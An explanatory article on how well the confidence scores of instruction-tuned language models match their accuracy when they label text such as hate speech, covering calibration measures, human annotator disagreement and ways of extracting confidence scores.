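# Calibration and confidence reporting of instruction-tuned language models on classification tasks

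## What calibration means when a language model classifies text

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. For a long time, people did this by training a dedicated program on thousands of hand-labelled examples. An instruction-tuned language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can classify text from a written description of the categories. Companies and social scientists now use such models to label far more text than they could pay people to read.

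A discussion site might use a language model to label every comment as hateful or not hateful. Some of the labels will be wrong, and the moderators cannot read every comment, so they would like to know which labels they can accept without checking. With each label they can also obtain a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that they would like to read as the probability that the label is correct. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the labels are correct. When a model is well calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with a score of 0.8 are correct.

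### From a prompt to a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To use the model as a classifier, the user writes a prompt that contains the text to classify, names the allowed labels and stops where the answer should begin. The most probable label is the answer.

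Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, set up hate speech detection this way with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. After each comment they added "Is this text hate speech? Only answer with one word, yes or no." They used whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability as the label.

Suppose that for some comment the model computes a score of 3.4 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No". Over these two labels the softmax gives

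P(Yes) = exp(3.4) / (exp(3.4) + exp(2.0)) = 29.96 / (29.96 + 7.39) ≈ 0.80

so the label is "hateful", with a confidence of 0.80. The scores matter only through their difference, the logit margin, which is 1.4 here. Dividing top and bottom by exp(3.4) gives the same probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)). A margin of 2.8 would give 0.94 and a margin of 0.2 would give 0.55. At −1.4 the label flips to "not hateful", again with a confidence of 0.80. Anything that shrinks the margins without changing their signs therefore lowers the model's confidence and leaves every label as it was.

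A language model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens besides the class labels, and some probability always goes to them. A model might put 0.56 on "Yes", 0.14 on "No" and the remaining 0.30 on openings such as "This" or "Sure". Dropping those openings and dividing the two label probabilities by their sum, 0.70, gives 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No".

A token confidence is a score that comes from these probabilities. Many commercial models do not expose the probabilities, but the user can ask the model to write out a number instead, which is called a stated confidence. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked for a probability for every category and used the category with the highest probability as the label.

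### The model's training and the text around the comment

The same comment and question can produce different scores, depending on how much training the model has had and what else is in the prompt.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text, so the user has to phrase a task as a document whose natural continuation is the answer. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model follow requests. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies. They often follow this with preference training, which raises the probability of the replies that people prefer when comparing several. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

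An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, a set of markers that divide the text into a system turn for standing instructions, user turns and assistant turns, but it can also run without one. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the two formats on the same multiple-choice questions. Without the template, the input was a plain document that introduced a multiple-choice question, listed the options and ended in "Answer:". With the template, the question was in the user's turn and "Answer:" began the assistant's turn. In both cases, they measured the probabilities of A, B, C and D immediately after "Answer:". On average, adding the template alone made calibration somewhat worse.

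A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an expert, a layperson or a member of a demographic group. People disagree about what is hateful, so some researchers use personas to try to reproduce the views of different annotators. Yuan and colleagues used the system turn to assign the model one of the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types and describe that type. The comment and the question stayed the same, but the persona can still change the margin between "Yes" and "No" because the model computes its scores from everything that precedes the answer.

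### Calibration and discrimination

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Ŷ for the label the classifier chooses, Y for the correct label and P̂ for the confidence score. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if, for each confidence level p, the share of correct labels among those it gives with confidence p is p. Calibration is a property of groups of labels. If the model labels a single comment with confidence 0.8, the label is either correct or wrong, and neither outcome refutes the 0.8. Testing calibration therefore requires many comments whose correct labels are already known.

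Calibration also depends on which comments are in the test set. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every label, and is right on 95% of comments in standard English and 65% of comments full of slang. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. On a forum where everyone writes slang, it is badly overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. On the standard English comments alone, it is underconfident, because its average confidence is lower than its accuracy.

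Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores rank correct labels above wrong ones, regardless of how high the scores are overall. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Two invented classifiers show that a classifier can have either property without the other. Each labels 1,000 comments and gets 800 right. The constant classifier gives every label a score of 0.80. The inflated classifier gives correct labels 0.99 and wrong labels 0.96.

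| | Constant classifier | Inflated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.984 |
| Wrong labels one would expect from the scores | 200 | 16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong labels among the 200 least confident | about 40, with ties broken at random | 200 |

The constant classifier is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help find the errors. A moderator still has to read all 1,000 comments to catch all 200 errors. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) mentions an even simpler case, in which a program that guesses at random between two labels and reports 50% confidence each time has no calibration error.

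The inflated classifier ranks its labels perfectly, but its scores are badly misleading if taken at face value. It is much easier to repair than the constant classifier. The site could use a modest sample of comments with known labels to find that labels scored 0.99 are right and those scored 0.96 are wrong, then replace the scores accordingly. Replacing scores can't fix the constant classifier, because any rule that changes 0.80 to another number makes the same change for correct and wrong labels.

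Real models have come close to the constant classifier. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three models detected indirectly expressed hate. On the hardest dataset, Latent Hatred, Mixtral-8x7b's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.080, but its AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token confidence (an error of 0.054 against 0.151) but ranked less well (an AUROC of 0.580 against 0.667). The scores bunched in a narrow range however difficult the data were, and calibration looked good when that range happened to lie near the model's accuracy.

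All three models are old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested recent commercial models that return a decision and a confidence value instead of text. One of them, Jev, was more accurate when its confidence was high. Another, Laya, could have a competitive Brier score (the squared distance between confidence and outcome) yet rank its correct decisions poorly and leave few that were safe to automate.

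Scores can also be useful when nobody has shown them to be calibrated. Wang and Li estimated quantities such as the difference in hate speech between platforms, using model labels for the whole collection of texts and human labels for a small part of it to correct the estimates. They compared the full set of stated probabilities with the bare labels for three models on three datasets. When each was used directly in the correction, the probabilities gave the smaller estimation error in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21%. Without any human labels, the probabilities gave the smaller error in only five of the nine. The scores therefore contained information beyond the label, but using it reliably required human labels.

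### Where the question came from

Statisticians studied calibration long before language models existed, largely because weather forecasters routinely attach probabilities to their forecasts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews when forecasters whose probabilities are consistent should expect to be well calibrated. They should always expect it if they learn how each earlier event turned out before making the next forecast, but without that feedback they should expect it only under stronger conditions. A language model that labels a million comments in one pass gets no such feedback.

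Modern interest in calibration within machine learning comes mainly from work by Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo's team compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a newer 110-layer network on the same image-recognition test. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo's team suggested an explanation, without claiming to have proved it, based on how networks are trained. Training minimises a loss that penalises low probability on the correct answer. Once a large network gets nearly every training example right, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and its accuracy on new data does not match that extra confidence.

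Early reports on large language models were more encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled with letters, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, and calibration generally improved with size. Calibration was sensitive to format, however, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse. They also briefly examined an RLHF version, which appeared very poorly calibrated until they flattened its probabilities with a single adjustment.

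A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same contrast on a set of exam questions. The base model was highly calibrated, and later training clearly reduced its calibration. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities. They suggested that preference training encourages a model to concentrate probability on the answer people like best, whereas the loss used in base training is lowest, on average over new data, when the probabilities equal the true frequencies.

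Tuning can worsen or improve a classifier's calibration, so the standard summary, "base models are calibrated and tuned ones are not", is too simple a rule for classifiers. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on sorting user requests by purpose. Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. The reports of 2022 and 2023 also drew mostly on questions with an answer key, and there is no answer key for classifying comments as hateful.

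### When can a label stand without a human look?

Suppose a wrong label does the discussion site 20 times as much damage as it costs to have a moderator read one comment, and the moderator is always right. If a label has probability p of being correct, accepting it without review does 20 × (1 − p) times as much damage, on average, as a review costs. The site should accept the label when this number is below 1, which happens when p is above 0.95.

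The constant classifier's scores never reach 0.95, so moderators read all 1,000 comments at a cost of 1,000. No other use of its scores does better, since accepting every label would let through 200 errors at a cost of 4,000. The inflated classifier's scores are always above 0.95, so a site that trusts them accepts every label and incurs the cost of 4,000. If the site had known how accurate the labels were at each score, it could have had moderators read only the 200 comments scored 0.96, at a cost of 200. Calibration makes the threshold correspond to the accuracy the site intends, and discrimination determines how much reading the threshold saves.

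In practice, some mistakes are worse than others. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns separate penalties to removing a harmless comment, leaving up a vicious one, and passing a comment to a human. Yadav applied this to a commercial classifier of the same type as Jev and Laya, using 142,658 public comments for which the share of human raters who had called each one toxic was known. When the classifier gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. The sample deliberately included many contested comments, which probably makes this gap wider than it would be on ordinary traffic, though the classifier did even worse on a random sample by Yadav's overall measure of calibration error. It is hard to call the classifier plainly wrong about a comment that half the raters consider toxic, so measuring how often it is right at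 0.97 requires first deciding what the correct label is when raters split.

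## Choosing the labels: correctness, majority vote and human disagreement

The reference labels in a calibration test are the answers counted as correct. They can record a verified fact, the answer most annotators chose, or the share of annotators who chose each answer. The same confidence scores can look well calibrated against one type of label and poorly calibrated against another.

### Facts, majorities and distributions

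For some categories, the correct label doesn't depend on who reads the text. An email that claims to come from a bank either came from that bank or did not, and an exam question usually has an answer key.

Even when a label records a fact, people may read the image differently. Each label in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, records the digit the writer was writing. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to relabel a sample of these images, with about six people per image. The most popular answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the images. The researchers repeated the exercise with artificial images that a program had made by blending two digits and then labelled. Nobody wrote these blended digits, so there is no fact about which digit they show. The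 most popular answer differed from the program's label on about 33% of them.

Hate speech, like the blended digits, often has no single correct label. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes offensive language and hate speech as categories that mix objective and subjective criteria and have no single gold standard, meaning no set of labels that everyone can treat as correct.

The usual substitute for a known correct label is the majority label, the one that most annotators of an item chose. In one much-used dataset, five Americans labelled each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. Five votes on two labels always produce a majority, but the majority label is the same whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2. According to *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), earlier classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases) of about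 0.91 on the unanimous tweets and 0.62 on the 3-to-2 tweets.

When annotators are closely divided, even a classifier that always predicts the majority view of the wider population will sometimes disagree with the recorded label. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a certain kind of tweet offensive. The majority of a randomly drawn panel of five would label it "not offensive" about 32% of the time. The classifier would therefore match the recorded label on such tweets only about 68% of the time, and its calibrated confidence would be 0.68. With panels of 101 people, it would match about 98% of the time. Calibrated confidence therefore depends partly on how many annotators label each tweet.

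With more than two labels, there may be no majority. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) studied whether news articles and other search results supported or opposed a claim, using four labels and three annotators per document. They discarded every document on which all three annotators differed. Removing these documents, along with empty and inaccessible pages, cut the dataset from 1,026 documents to 897. Tests against majority labels can therefore leave out the most contested items.

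The label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label, keeps the information that the majority label discards. If three of five annotators label a tweet offensive, its distribution is 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive. A simple way to compare this distribution with a model's probabilities is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the model gives 0.9 and 0.1 for this tweet, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

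### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often report how well a model agrees with people before they look at its confidence. The raw share of matching labels can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. Suppose a model and a human annotator label the same 100 comments:

| | Annotator: hateful | Annotator: not hateful | Total |
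|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hateful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Model: not hateful | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 comments, so the observed agreement is 0.84. If each had handed out the same number of "hateful" labels at random, both would have said "hateful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comments and "not hateful" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two labellers achieved:

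κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

If an annotator labels 80% of comments "not hateful", a model that gives every comment that label will agree with the annotator 80% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa will be 0. For more than two labellers, researchers use measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance agreement.

On many tasks, language models now agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labelled web pages, six people sorted 1,150 documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and education level. Measured by average kappa, each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people.

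That result does not show that the models were more often right, because a labeller who always gives the most popular answer agrees with individual annotators more than they agree with each other. If annotators split 6 to 4, a model that picks the majority label matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators match each other about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

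Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked at which texts caused the disagreement. They took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models and three PhD students label 100 texts per task from the same written instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. Texts that divided the students also divided the models. When the researchers clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and models. Some disagreement therefore comes from vague instructions, and clarifying them can remove it before anyone measures calibration.

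Kappa is calculated only from the labels, so two models that choose the same labels have the same kappa with every annotator, even if one always reports a confidence of 0.6 and the other always reports 1.0. High agreement with the majority is therefore no evidence that a model can distinguish unanimous items from contested ones.

### A 6-to-4 split

Suppose ten annotators label each of 100 comments and split 6 to 4 on every one. A model always picks the majority label and gives it a confidence of 0.6. If the majority labels count as correct, the model is right on all 100 comments, so its confidence is 0.40 too low. If the correct label for each comment is instead that of one annotator drawn at random, the model is right 60% of the time on average, so it is perfectly calibrated.

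A second model picks the same labels with a confidence of 1.0, and its results are the reverse:

| Reference | Share of labels that match | Gap at confidence 0.6 | Gap at confidence 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Randomly drawn annotator | 60% on average | 0 | 0.40 |

The second model predicts the outcome of the vote perfectly, but its confidence of 1.0 does not mean that every annotator would accept the label, since four in ten would object to it.

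*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues against measuring calibration with majority labels when people disagree. It starts from the plausible requirement that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities equal the shares of people who would choose each label. This classifier always picks the majority label, so its accuracy against that label is 100%, but its average confidence is below 100% whenever people disagree. Calibration measures based on the majority label therefore rate it as underconfident, and its score could improve only if its probabilities departed from the human shares.

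They demonstrated the problem on items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given another sentence. Its makers had chosen sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about. When asked whether a woman crafting a design on a loom is sewing, 35 people chose "correct", 31 "neither" and 34 "incorrect". The researchers compared three classifiers. The first reproduced the annotators' vote shares. The second was RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained for the task. The third was the same RoBERTa after temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor.

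| Classifier | Accuracy against majority | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' vote shares | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The classifier with perfect knowledge of the annotators had the highest ECE. Its ECE of 0.25 is the average share of annotators who didn't choose the majority label. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but barely moved its probabilities towards the vote shares, and the two matched almost exactly on fewer items than before.

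Baan and colleagues propose measuring the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares for each item. Unlike ordinary calibration, we can use this measure to test the probabilities for a single item, if enough annotators have labeled it.

The same conflict can appear when developers train a classifier to reproduce disagreement. Muscato and colleagues trained one copy of a larger RoBERTa model on majority labels and another on labels that kept the annotators' different views. The first copy had an accuracy of 56.1% and an average confidence of 57.3%. The second was more accurate, at 60.4%, but its average confidence was only 48.8%, so it was underconfident by almost 12 percentage points when judged against the majority label. The evidence is weak because the test set had only 139 documents, and the second copy classified just six more of them correctly.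 With BERT-large, training on the annotators' different views raised average confidence instead.

### Why many uses still need one label

A discussion site has to either remove a comment or keep it. If its rule is to remove whatever most of its moderators would remove, it needs to predict the majority label. For that site, the model with a confidence of 1.0 is better calibrated in the 6-to-4 example, and the disagreement of four moderators in ten is not an error in the model's scores.

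How to treat disagreement also depends on the instructions annotators were given. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, a follow-up paper by Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), draws on a distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling asks annotators for their own views, so a split vote shows that people's views differ. Prescriptive labelling asks them all to apply one consistent reading, so an annotator who departs from it has made a mistake. For example, if a site's policy plainly bans a certain slur, a model should be confident that a comment containing it breaks the rules, even if some annotators would have let it pass.

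Label distributions are coarse when there are few annotators. With five, each label's share can only change in steps of 0.2, and one careless annotator can shift it by a full step. The distribution also depends on who the annotators are. A 50-50 split may combine one community that almost always finds a phrase offensive with another that almost never does, in which case the average describes neither. Persona prompts are one attempt to recover the separate views.

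These replies limit the 2022 argument but don't refute it. Calibration against the majority label is a sensible test when a site needs the majority's decision, but it is misleading as a test of whether a model's confidence reflects how much people disagree.

In the 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues conclude that one set of probabilities cannot show both how people's labels vary and how likely the model is to be wrong. If a model gives 0.5 to each of two labels, the reader can't tell whether people are evenly split or the model can't classify the text reliably. Baan and colleagues recommend using the probabilities for the variation among people and estimating the chance of a model error separately, for example with a second program trained to predict mistakes.

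### Do models know when people disagree?

A model can represent human disagreement only if its probabilities spread more evenly when people's votes do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens on 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five people marked each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The sample deliberately included 500 comments on which the annotators fully agreed and 500 on which no two shared a label.

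Four language models labelled each comment 40 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary. The researchers used the share of replies naming each emotion as the model's distribution. For comparison, they included a RoBERTa model already trained on GoEmotions.

The study used two measures. The first, Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The second was the rank correlation between the entropy of the human votes and that of the model's replies. Entropy is 0 when all the votes or replies fall on one label, and it grows as the distribution spreads out.

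| Model | Divergence from annotators | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The four language models' replies were thus only slightly more varied where people disagreed more. Much of the divergence arose simply because the models often chose different emotions from the annotators. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the models' divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four partly because it often defaulted to "neutral".

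The correlations address disagreement more directly, but they probably understate how well the models predict it, because three to five votes give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. That would lower the correlation even for a perfect model. RoBERTa had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same dataset's annotators. The researchers repeated the work with 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, which has numerical ratings of emotion, bringing the total to 640,000 replies. There too, the models followed human ratings much better on how pleasant a text was than on how much excitement or control it expressed.

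Token probabilities can also misstate disagreement when several labels may apply at once. If all annotators agree that a message expresses both joy and surprise, both labels have an annotator share of 1.0. But the softmax makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't give both labels a probability of 1.0 at the same step.

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models tend to put almost all the probability on one label at each step as they write a list of labels. The effect was stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning. On a set of tweets labelled with 11 emotions, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step failed to come next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. A low probability for "surprise" at the first step may therefore mean only that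 the model is about to write "joy" first.

Concentrating probability on one label matters for single-label tasks too. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, Ma and colleagues added up the absolute differences between Llama 3 70B's probability for each label and the share of annotators who chose it. The total averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 is a perfect match. When they replaced the probabilities with 1 for the model's chosen label and 0 for the others, the average rose only to 0.90. The probabilities therefore described the annotators' views only a little better than the chosen label alone.

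Asking a model directly how people would vote seems to capture the spread of human labels better than counting its repeated answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotion and chatbot preference data. The model either estimated the proportion of annotators who would choose a label, or was asked ten times for the most likely human label and had its answers counted. The direct estimate came closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of the paired comparisons on a random sample of items, but counting answers usually predicted the majority label better. The weak correlations in the emotion study may therefore be partly due to its reliance on repeated replies.

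Ni and colleagues also found that training affects how closely a model matches the distribution of human labels when annotators disagree. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions trained to reason at length on problems that have checkable answers. On items where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, the reasoning-trained versions came closer to the human distribution than the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons. They note that such training rewards finding a single right answer, while these items have more than one defensible answer.

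The probabilities that newer commercial models write out do reflect human disagreement to some extent. Wang and Li compared the stated probabilities of three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with the votes of five people on each of 3,575 news sentences, which the annotators had labelled factual, opinion or mixed. For every model, the full probabilities were closer to the vote shares than the bare label was, with an average divergence of 0.13 to 0.16 instead of 0.26 to 0.30. When a model labelled a sentence factual or opinion, higher confidence generally went with more human votes for that label, but there was no such pattern for mixed. The improvement over bare labels was smaller on hate speech, where GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence fell only from 0.293 to 0.268.

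Making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily bring its confidence closer to the split among human annotators. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) added two worked examples to the prompts of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. Accuracy against the majority label rose in all six combinations of model and task. The average distance between the models' stated confidence and the annotators' vote shares also rose in four combinations, and fell in the two that involved offensive language. On sarcasm, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 49% to 56%, while this distance grew from 0.42 to 0.45.

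### Matching the reference to the purpose

The reference label should come from whatever would show whether a decision based on the predicted label was right. If a later check can establish the correct label, such as whether an email was fraudulent, the reference is the result of that check, even if most readers would have guessed differently. Low confidence should then mean that the model is likely to be wrong.

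When an organisation has to make one decision about each comment under its own rules, the correct label is the one its authorised decision-makers would give. This may be the majority label of a trained panel or the ruling of a senior moderator. The majority label of hired annotators is a good substitute only if they follow the same rules. Low model confidence should mean that the decision-makers would probably choose a different label, and sending the comment to one of them can correct the error.

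If the aim is to estimate how people see a text, such as how many users will find a comment offensive, the reference is the distribution of labels among those users. A confidence near 0.5 on a two-label task should then mean that people are about evenly split on the item. Asking another moderator would add a vote but would not resolve the disagreement. A site that needs both a decision and a warning about controversy needs two scores, each tested against its own reference. In the 6-to-4 example, the score of 1.0 would be useful for predicting the majority label, and the score of 0.6 for estimating how many people will agree with it.

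## Obtaining a confidence score from the model

Some methods of getting a confidence score for a label need the model's token probabilities, which anyone running an open model can compute but many commercial services withhold. Others need only the text of the model's replies. The methods can give very different scores for the same label.

### The probability of the label token

The cheapest method is the one from the hate speech example, where the prompt asks for a label and nothing else. For film reviews, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked for a label from "negative" and "positive", with no explanation. In general, the score is

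confidence in label k = P(k) / (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(K)), for K allowed labels.

Several tokens can stand for the same label, such as "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it. Their probabilities should be added before the division. The method requires one call to the model and no extra output.

The sum in the denominator is also worth keeping, because it is the total probability the model puts on the candidate answers. If a model puts 0.015 on "Yes" and 0.005 on "No", the confidence in "Yes" is 0.75, the same as if the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25. But 98% of the probability is on replies that begin some other way, so the model would almost never reply "Yes" despite the confidence of 0.75.

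### Replies that begin with something else

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead. The model may open with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is", so that the label comes later. Or the first token may look like a label without being one, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". A yes-or-no classifier has the same problem with the "No" in a reply that begins "No doubt this is hateful".

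The effect was large on some older models. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote out. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%.

One remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Cappelletti's team began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measured the probabilities of the option letters after it. Across 14 tests, this raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models they tried, by between 1.8 percentage points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). It also improved calibration. Putting an instruction in the prompt instead was less reliable. On MMLU, it raised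 Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Ministral-8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%.

Prefilling requires writing the start of the assistant's turn, which not every commercial service allows. It also makes a model give a label when it would otherwise have refused to answer, so anyone who wants to know about refusals has to check for them separately.

### Labels of several tokens

Many labels are longer than one token. Suppose a model rates a review on a five-point scale and generates "very" first with probability 0.60. After "very", it generates "positive" with probability 0.70 and "negative" with probability 0.30.

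| Label | Probability of the whole label | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.65 |
| positive | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| neutral | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| very negative | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.42 |

"Very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token, so the first token alone cannot separate them. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a label gives the probability that the model writes that label, and these products can then be renormalised over the allowed labels.

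Some researchers instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this for labels of several tokens. Averaging stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long, which helps when answers can have any length. With a fixed list of labels, however, it can rank the labels in the wrong order. In the example, it ranks "very negative" above "positive", although the model would write "positive" more often.

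The simplest solution is to give each label a one-token code, such as a letter, but models can favour certain lettered options whatever their content. *My Answer is C* found more of this bias in first-token probabilities than in written answers.

### Stated confidence

Merdjanovska's team obtained a stated confidence by asking the model for a label and a number from 0 to 100. A reply of "positive, 85%", for example, becomes a score of 0.85. The idea goes back to 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to add phrases such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). Researchers now usually ask the model for its confidence without special training.

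If the model states its confidence in phrases, the user has to decide what number each phrase stands for. Phrases also tend to be coarser than numbers. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks and chose the label by vote. An unweighted vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases, from "Uncertain" to "Very confident", raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a number from 0 to 10 instead raised it to 78.3%.

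Another variant is to ask the model for the two most likely labels and a probability for each, then use the probability of the top one as the confidence score. In Merdjanovska's tests, this lowered the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.235 to 0.202 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.184 to 0.131. This may be because the model has to leave some probability for the alternative.

Stated confidence can be read from a model's text output alone, but only if the output follows the expected format. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models to put a percentage after the word "Probability:". Four did so almost every time, while Llama-3-8B left the word out of about three-quarters of its replies. Discarding such replies changes which items the test covers, so the number discarded belongs in any report of the results.

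### Asking whether the label is true

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, takes two steps. The model first labels the comment. A second prompt then shows the comment with the proposed label and asks whether that label is true or false. The score is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)),

with both probabilities taken at the start of the second reply. This requires token probabilities and a second call that includes the comment again, so it costs roughly twice as much as labelling alone. In return, the score always depends on the same two words, however long the label is.

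In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a version that works with text alone. In a separate chat, they showed the model the question and the answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

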